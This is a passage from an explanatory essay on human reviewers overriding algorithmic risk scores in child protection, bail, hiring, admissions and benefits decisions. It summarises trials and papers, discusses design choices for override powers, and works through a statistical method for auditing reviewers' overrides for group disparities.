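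Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. A fall that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a drop that would arise by chance about 5% of the time. They had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. The share of children with the most extreme harm fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. That result is statistically stronger, but they had not planned the test in advance.

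The overall rate of investigation stayed at about 30%, so the improvement probably came from choosing different families. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, those whose team had seen a score had slightly less harm afterwards, although this difference was borderline. When investigators visited a home, they recorded an injury for about 11% of children in the group with scores and 6% in the group without.

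Workers investigated children at nearly the same rate at every score, with or without the tool. Although the children did better, treating the top 30% of scores as recommendations to investigate would have put the workers' override rate at about 42%, which would look like algorithm aversion.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave teams a quick summary of a family's history, leaving them more time to think about what had changed. When a score was available, the teams' notes more often contained words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion was long. Both findings fit this explanation, but the trial did not test it separately from others, such as the score reminding workers to consider the past.

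### Results for Black children

In the trial, low-scoring Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children when reviewers didn't have the tool, but the rates were similar when they did. The disparity seems to have come from the reviewers' own decisions, and the score helped remove it.

The finding rests on very few children. Only 170 children in the trial, or 3.6%, were Black, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Siblings share a decision, so there were probably even fewer separate decisions. Investigations of Black children fell by 13 points across all scores, but that estimate is imprecise. Grimon and Mills did not detect more harm among the low-scoring Black children, although they could easily have missed it with so few.

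The estimated gaps in hospital harm also shrank by 50% to 80% for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a problem with a software command. There is moderately good evidence that the scores helped children on average, but only suggestive evidence that they made harm more equal.

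### The algorithm-only rule that nobody ran

Workers in both groups of the trial had full discretion, so the trial itself does not show whether the algorithm would have done better alone. The county could not legally have tested this, because state law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. The law also bars an investigation when the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect, however high the score.

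Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the 30% of children with the highest algorithmic scores had been the ones investigated. For this, they sorted the children whose teams had seen no score into four groups.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
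| **Workers did not investigate** | Try a range of possible benefits from an investigation | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right favours the algorithm, because it treats every investigation that the algorithm would have skipped as unnecessary. For the group in the bottom left, the estimated harm is

max(*y* − *R*, *H*)

where *y* is the harm the child actually suffered, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and *H* is the lowest possible value, meaning no hospital visits of the relevant kinds. If a child's harm was 0.8 and an investigation would have reduced it by 0.5, the estimate is 0.3.

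For any benefit up to one standard deviation, which is already very large, workers with the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is encouraging for the workers because they were compared with a best case, but it does not prove that they beat the algorithm. This algorithm also could not use the caller's allegation, and one that could might do better.

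Estimating who would have faced investigation takes fewer assumptions, because it requires only the scores. Under the algorithm alone, Hispanic and low-income children would have faced investigation more often than when workers decided without it. When workers had the score, gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and income were smaller than under the algorithm alone, though some of the estimates are imprecise. As in Allegheny County, part of this is arithmetic, because workers investigated at nearly the same rate whatever the score. Groups with higher scores were therefore bound to be investigated less often than under a rule that followed the score.

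### Why the results differ from bail

Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, and Kentucky's judges ended with a wider racial gap than the recommendations they received would have produced. Some of the contrast with child protection arises because the Colorado trial compared workers who had a score with workers who didn't, while the bail study compared judges with an algorithm.

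Kentucky and Allegheny County are easier to compare because both studies estimated the racial gap that strict adherence to the algorithm would have produced. That gap was 3.3 points in Kentucky and 15 to 18 points in Allegheny County, so Allegheny's reviewers had far more room to narrow it. Geography may also have mattered, since Kentucky's gap arose mainly between judges in different counties, while a single hotline serves all of Allegheny County.

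Four features of the hotline work may also have helped. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Hotline workers | Bail judges | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive information | Learn the caller's allegation | In the city study, mostly had a short report | The glitch and the Colorado notes fit, but no study varied it |
| Team discussion | Teams in Colorado, worker and supervisor in Allegheny County | Usually one judge, for a few minutes | Equity gains were larger in bigger teams on some measures, but team size was not random |
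| Score without a binding recommendation | Colorado had only a score, Allegheny County also had flags | Received recommendations that they could override | Albright tested recommendations for judges, but nobody has for hotline workers |
| Equity as an accepted aim | Colorado workers said they wanted greater equality | In the city study, the law limited them to the risk of misconduct | No study tested it |

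The best-supported explanation is that workers had information the tool lacked, such as the allegation, which often determines whether a visit is necessary. The Colorado agency deliberately kept the tool's scope narrow, and Grimon and Mills think it helped that workers knew what the score left out. But extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides, since the weaker bail judges also had it and used it badly.

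The case for team discussion is weaker. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado. Some of the referrals came with a risk score. Teams welcomed scores that matched their own judgement and never questioned them. When a score conflicted with their judgement, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to old events. Only two decisions changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered the child's cuts after seeing a score of 16.

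This is close to selective adherence, and it happened in teams much like those in the trial. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to reach an initial view before checking the score, whereas in the trial they checked it after hearing the allegation and then deliberated. People who have announced a decision may look for reasons to keep it. Douglas County's workers were also less sure what the score contained, and some assumed that it included parents' criminal records, which it did not. Either difference could explain why scores seemed to help in the trial and changed so little in Douglas County, but nobody has tested either explanation.

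The form of the advice may matter too. A score can prompt a team to look harder at a family, while a recommendation gives the team something to accept or reject. In Kentucky, adding a recommendation to an existing score changed decisions and affected groups unequally. Allegheny County's flags were closer to recommendations than anything in the Colorado trial, and the only hint of automation bias in Allegheny came from mistaken flags. Even with these strong recommendations, workers used their judgement and investigated only two-thirds of flagged cases.

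Concern for equality is the hardest of the four to assess. Child protection workers can openly say that they want to avoid investigating Black families without good reason, and that wish may have made them more willing to reconsider when a Black child had a low score. It could also do harm by leading them to overlook a child in danger. The Colorado trial had too few Black children to show which happened, and a larger trial would need to track the health of the children workers chose not to investigate.

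## Designing and checking a reviewer's power to override

Child protection teams in Colorado seem to have made better decisions when they had an algorithm's score and full freedom to ignore it. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied had similar freedom but did worse than the algorithm. A law that only requires a human reviewer could lead to either result.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that lawmakers have ignored this problem. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the human's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. The texts rarely cite evidence that reviewers protect anyone.

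Green doubts that any of the three approaches works. An organisation can get round the first by adding a token reviewer. Green reads the research as showing that people mostly override algorithms when they shouldn't, in which case discretion does little good. "Meaningful" involvement usually means that reviewers have the authority to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But many judges already have the authority to disagree and use it badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even after training.

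One reason to expect such failures is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone, and people with algorithms. People with algorithms performed best in only 16 of them.

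Green's second complaint is that a reviewer makes a bad tool look safe and takes the blame when the tool fails. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

### Green's alternative and the replies to it

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would publish a report on whether the tool suits the decision, with evidence that staff can oversee it. The agency could rely mostly on the algorithm if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, but people should decide alone if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if experiments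 showed that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has approved surveillance technology since 2018.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, think the evidence is more mixed than Green suggests, since operators sometimes catch a machine's errors. They give four conditions for oversight to work. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the case and the system, be in control of their own actions (e.g. not exhausted or bored), and want to reduce the risk. The weaker bail judges met the first condition, but apparently not the second.

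*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) criticises arguments for human oversight that list a machine's weaknesses without examining those of humans. Green would agree, but the point also counts against requiring strong proof before an agency adopts a new tool. While the agency gathers its evidence, its staff go on deciding as before, though nobody has required proof that they decide well. Green answers that an agency that turns down an algorithm can still reform itself in other ways.

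Green's first complaint seems right about many courts but too sweeping about child protection. The Colorado trial also suggests a compromise, because the county tested the tool and its reviewers together on real cases. The second complaint holds even if reviewers are excellent, because correcting a tool's errors doesn't justify using a tool that violates people's rights when it works as intended.

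### Discretion as six separate choices

An agency that keeps its reviewers still has to decide what they may do. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act concentrates on suppliers and so neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. The organisation that uses the tool controls much of that context.

An organization can choose which cases reviewers see. If they see only those where the algorithm's confidence is low, everybody else gets consistent treatment and reviewers have more time for each file, but nobody catches the mistakes the algorithm makes with high confidence. Any prejudice among reviewers will also fall mainly on groups that are hard for the algorithm to assess, such as immigrants with short credit histories. Sterz and colleagues describe a version, tested by other researchers, in which the algorithm produces a set of answers that very probably includes the right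 one. If the set has only one answer, that answer becomes the decision, and otherwise a human picks from the set. Restricting people to the set made decisions more accurate on some tasks, but the researchers didn't test fairness between groups.

The agency can also limit the grounds for an override, for instance to relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. This should reduce inconsistency and prejudice, because reviewers could no longer override a recommendation on a hunch. It would also block some good corrections that nobody foresaw, unless the list of grounds ends with "any other relevant fact" and the reviewer has to name that fact. No experiment seems to have compared limited with unlimited grounds. The bail study is discouraging, however, because the law already restricted those judges to facts about the risk of misconduct.

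A third choice is the direction in which reviewers may override. An agency could let them turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse, so that nobody loses an approval in review. In case (b) of the earlier lending example, the reviewer's overrides created a 16-point gap by helping 40 people in group A and harming 40 in group B. Under a one-way rule, only the overrides that helped group A would stand, and the gap would be 8 points. But in case (c), where the tool itself produced a 16-point gap, the same rule would let the reviewer remove only half of it. A one-way rule therefore limits both the harm a prejudiced reviewer can do and the bias a reviewer can correct. It doesn't suit hiring for a fixed number of jobs, where helping one applicant means turning down another. Researchers do not appear to have tested one-way overrides.

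Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they overrode a recommendation, and Allegheny County's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval only to go against a flag. Such rules make agreeing easier than overriding. Requiring reasons for both would remove that advantage and show managers whether reviewers weigh the same facts in the same way. It might deter some prejudice, though a prejudiced reviewer can usually find a respectable reason. To save time, an agency could ask for reasons for every override and a random sample of agreements. Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, and requiring reasons for agreements too is, if anything, less studied. Some evidence supports having people make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation, although teams in Douglas County who were supposed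 to do this tended to explain away scores they disliked.

Some reviewers are consistently better than others, as some of the bail judges were. An agency could send difficult cases to reviewers with good records, which should lead to more correct overrides. It could also assign files at random, which would stop one group from getting mostly strict reviewers. Much of Kentucky's racial gap arose that way. Strict and generous reviewers would still disagree, but random assignment would make them easier to compare. The evidence for both ideas comes from studies of existing courts, not from trials of reassigning cases.

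Finally, one reviewer can decide alone, or several can decide by majority vote. Voting can make decisions more consistent. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of approving a particular file. Two reviewers working separately would disagree 32% of the time. A panel of three voting independently would approve the file 90% of the time, and two such panels would disagree 19% of the time. But voting does not remove a prejudice that reviewers share, and can increase its effect. If every reviewer has a 60% chance of approving any borderline file from group A and a 40% chance for group B, panels of three will approve about 65% and 35%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

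Discussion might help more than voting because team members can share facts, but the evidence from child protection teams is only suggestive. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop their expertise by talking and disagreeing with colleagues, and that confident-looking output from an AI system may discourage them from asking for advice. If so, an agency that replaces a team with one reviewer using an AI system may gradually end up with less skilled reviewers.

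### Recommendations designed around the reviewer

An agency can also change what the tool recommends. Most designers build the tool that would make the best decisions alone. McLaughlin and Spiess tested whether people who follow a tool only some of the time would make better decisions with a different one.

In an online study, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants saw the job an applicant wanted (engineering, sales or communications), while the tool received only a personality type from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. All participants could consult a chart showing how job and personality type together determined who was good. With either piece of information alone, at most 76% of decisions would be correct. Participants earned a $2 bonus if a randomly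 chosen decision was correct.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four tools or to none. The "predictive" tool gave the recommendations that would be most accurate if everyone followed them. The "complementary" tool ignored engineers, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway, and gave the best recommendations for everyone else. Two "triage" versions made no recommendation for types B and C.

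| Tool | Correct decisions | Departures from recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive with triage | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary with triage | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The predictive and complementary tools differed only in what they recommended for type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, so the predictive tool recommended hiring them. But fewer than half of those who wanted sales or communications jobs were good, and these were the applicants participants were unsure of. The complementary tool gave the right advice about them by recommending that all type E applicants be rejected. This was bad advice about engineers, but participants mostly ignored it when judging them.

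The complementary tool led to the best decisions, even though it would have done worse than the predictive one if people had followed it blindly. People using either complementary tool or the predictive triage tool did better than people alone and better than any algorithm could have done alone. They also overrode more often, so an agency that treated a rising override rate as a sign of trouble might drop the better tool.

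The experiment suited this approach unusually well because the researchers knew exactly what participants knew, and participants could see which recommendations to ignore. In a real company, a rushed manager might follow a tool's advice to reject a good engineer. McLaughlin and Spiess measured accuracy and did not study differences between groups. If managers followed a tool selectively because of prejudice, a designer who fitted the tool to their habits could build that prejudice into it. Someone would have to check which candidates' recommendations managers were ignoring, and why.

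### Two scores for the same college applicant

Reviewers can also let a tool's arbitrary features affect their decisions. Two equally accurate models may give the same person quite different scores, so the person's chances could depend on which model the organisation bought. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, at a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle.

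The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Officers saw only one score per applicant and did not know which model had produced it. The study therefore tested whether disagreement between the models affected decisions. It did not test how officers respond to being told that a score is uncertain.

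Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary variation had little effect. That conclusion is reasonable on average, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect at the top of the confidence interval would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The researchers also found no clear effect in any demographic group.

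The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them while sensibly discounting small differences. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations or show whether the officers were consistent with each other. Which explanation is right matters for design, because officers who ignore a score avoid its quirks but also lose its information. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cut-off or recommendation. That may have helped, but the researchers did not vary the presentation.

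Other organisations could copy the method. A lender with two equally good models could randomise which model's score its officers see and learn how much its decisions depend on the choice of model, without scoring anybody with a model it knew to be worse.

### Warnings about a tool's bias

Reviewers might make fairer decisions if the screen warned them that a tool was biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 American non-experts, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women, to decide whether to grant parole.

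Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the tool's supposed bias against Black or white prisoners. There was no real tool. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that they carried no useful information, and generated the charts at random. The prisoners' profiles came from real records, which the researchers copied across races and sexes so that reoffending was equally common in each group.

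The main measure was the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white prisoners, regardless of which was higher. The average gap fell from 26.6 points when people decided alone to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

The number of decisions can explain this fall without any change in fairness. Someone who decides alone sees only four Black and four white prisoners. If they get three of the four white prisoners right and two of the four Black prisoners right, the gap is 25 points because of a single decision. Chance differences like this shrink as people make more decisions. The table compares the reported gaps with those expected from unprejudiced participants who are right 60% of the time, which is about the accuracy in all three conditions.

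| Condition | Decisions per race | Gap reported | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With recommendations | 8 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 16 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation run before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of cases across conditions. But the reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are not evidence that participants started out prejudiced or that the charts helped. The share of participants' parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, but overall accuracy did not change. Participants also found the system with charts harder to use. A better test would give people the same number of cases in every condition and record which group each gap favoured.

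### Auditing overrides

Whatever design an organisation chooses, it needs to check what its reviewers do with it. A single file rarely reveals a pattern across groups. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore distinguish people who correct individual outputs from people who monitor many decisions over days or weeks, and give group fairness as an example of what the second kind should watch. Green also recommends tracking overrides for racial disparities. An audit could proceed as follows:

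1. Log the score, the recommendation and the cut-off before the reviewer decides, along with the reviewer's identity and the time taken. Scores that somebody recalculates later may reflect facts that emerged after the decision.
2. Keep data on group membership where auditors can see it and reviewers can't.
3. Separate overrides by direction.
4. Compare override rates between groups at equal scores, and then do the same for files that had the same reviewer.
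5. Find out which overrides were right, wherever outcomes are visible.
6. Give several reviewers the same files to measure inconsistency, and include pairs of files that differ only in the person's apparent group.

Suppose a public agency uses a tool to estimate the chance that a housing benefit claimant is not entitled to the benefit. The tool recommends refusal if the estimate is above a cut-off. In one year it recommends refusing 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and reviewers grant some of them anyway.

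| Score | Group A claims granted | Group B claims granted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut-off | 180 of 600 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 5 points |
| Well above the cut-off | 40 of 400 (10%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 5 points |
| All recommended refusals | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 9 points |

The overall gap is 9 points, but 4 of them arise because more of group B's claims have high scores, which reviewers seldom override. At equal scores the gap is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8. The auditors also find that reviewers refused 3% of the claims that the tool recommended granting in each group, so the disparity comes from which recommended denials the reviewers overturn. The auditors should separately check whether the scores are fair to group B.

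### Skill and threshold

The gap could mean that reviewers demand more evidence from group B, or that they are worse at recognising which of its members qualify. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell a signal from noise, and it can separate these two explanations.

Here the signal is a claimant whom the tool wrongly recommends refusing. If the reviewer grants that person's claim, it is a hit. If the reviewer grants the claim of somebody who isn't entitled, it is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with a stronger or weaker impression that the claimant qualifies, and that the reviewer grants the claim if the impression exceeds a threshold. Among people who don't qualify, these impressions vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. Among people who do, they vary in the same way around a higher average, called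 *d′*. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

skill: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *t* = −*z*(*F*)

A reviewer with a *d′* of zero grants qualified and unqualified claims at the same rate, which is no better than chance. A more lenient reviewer has a lower *t* and so grants more qualified claims (hits) but also more unqualified ones (false alarms).

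The calculation requires knowing whether each person qualified, even those whom reviewers refused. A lender usually can't find this out, but a benefits agency can have investigators re-examine the files. Suppose they examine every claim just above the cut-off and find that a quarter of the claimants in each group were entitled to the benefit. The table shows group A's results and two possible results for group B.

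| | Group A | Group B, first possibility | Group B, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 180 of 600 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Hits | 105 of 150 (70%) | 63 of 100 (63%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| False alarms | 75 of 450 (17%) | 37 of 300 (12%) | 50 of 300 (17%) |
| Skill (*d′*) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Threshold (*t*) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In the first possibility, reviewers judge both groups equally well but are stricter with group B. They may be prejudiced, or stricter reviewers may handle more of group B's claims, so the auditors should compare files that had the same reviewer. In the second, reviewers apply the same threshold but are worse at recognising group B's valid claims, perhaps because the documents are in another language. A translator might help these claimants a lot, while a warning about prejudice would do little. Both possibilities produce the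 same override rates, so the agency could not have chosen a remedy from the log alone.

The investigators should not know the claimant's group or the reviewer's decision, or they may repeat the bias they are looking for. More files would also help, because with these numbers the difference between hit rates of 70% and 63% could easily be due to chance.

### How many cases an audit needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between two override rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about this many files in each group:

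*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 15% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 files per group. For rates of 30% and 25%, it takes about 1,250. A 10-point gap takes far fewer, about 200 per group for rates of 20% and 10%.

These figures count only files with the relevant recommendation. If the tool recommends refusing one claim in five, the auditor needs 4,500 claims from each group to find 900 recommended refusals in each. The audit needs more files in total when one group is a small minority. If a tenth of the files come from group B and group B has the 15% rate, the auditor needs about 460 files from group B and 4,100 from group A.

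A reviewer who handles 50 recommended refusals a month, split evenly between the two groups, would take three years to review 900 from each. An agency can therefore find a 5-point gap across a department fairly quickly, but can seldom find one in an individual's ordinary work. Test files that differ only in the claimant's group are better for checking an individual, because they remove most of the other variation.

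### Whether limits turn reviewers into rubber stamps

A critic might say that these controls defeat the purpose of having a reviewer. European law requires a person with real authority to change the result. Reviewers who may override only on listed grounds, must write down their reasons, and know that auditors are counting their overrides may decide that it is safer to agree with the algorithm. Lee and colleagues cite research by Anupama Jolly and others, which found that people working with algorithms that restrict their autonomy felt less responsible for what they did.

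The objection is strong against some limits. A reviewer has no real authority if they can't act on a decisive fact because it isn't on the list, or if they need permission that a supervisor never gives. A one-way rule could also conflict with the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to reverse the system's output in any particular situation.

The objection that constraints on overriding reduce review to a formality is weaker against having to give reasons or face a later audit. Judges explain their decisions and higher courts check them, yet judges still have authority. Having to give reasons or get approval may well have discouraged some overrides, but Kentucky's judges still overrode about half of the recommendations for lenient bail, and Allegheny County's workers still declined to investigate about a third of flagged cases.

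Regulators could make matters worse by judging reviewers' authority by how often they override the tool. Green notes that European and British guidance treats too-frequent agreement by a reviewer as a sign that the decision is really automated. But if a tool is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and a reviewer overrides 10, at least 8 of the overrides are mistakes. A better test is to count how many of the known errors in a noise audit the reviewers correct, because this gives no credit for overriding correct decisions.

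The time an override takes may matter more than any written limit. If agreeing takes ten seconds and overriding takes twenty minutes of forms, reviewers with a daily target will tend to agree, however much formal authority they have. An organisation can check for this by logging the time spent on each decision, and can respond by shortening the form or lowering the target.
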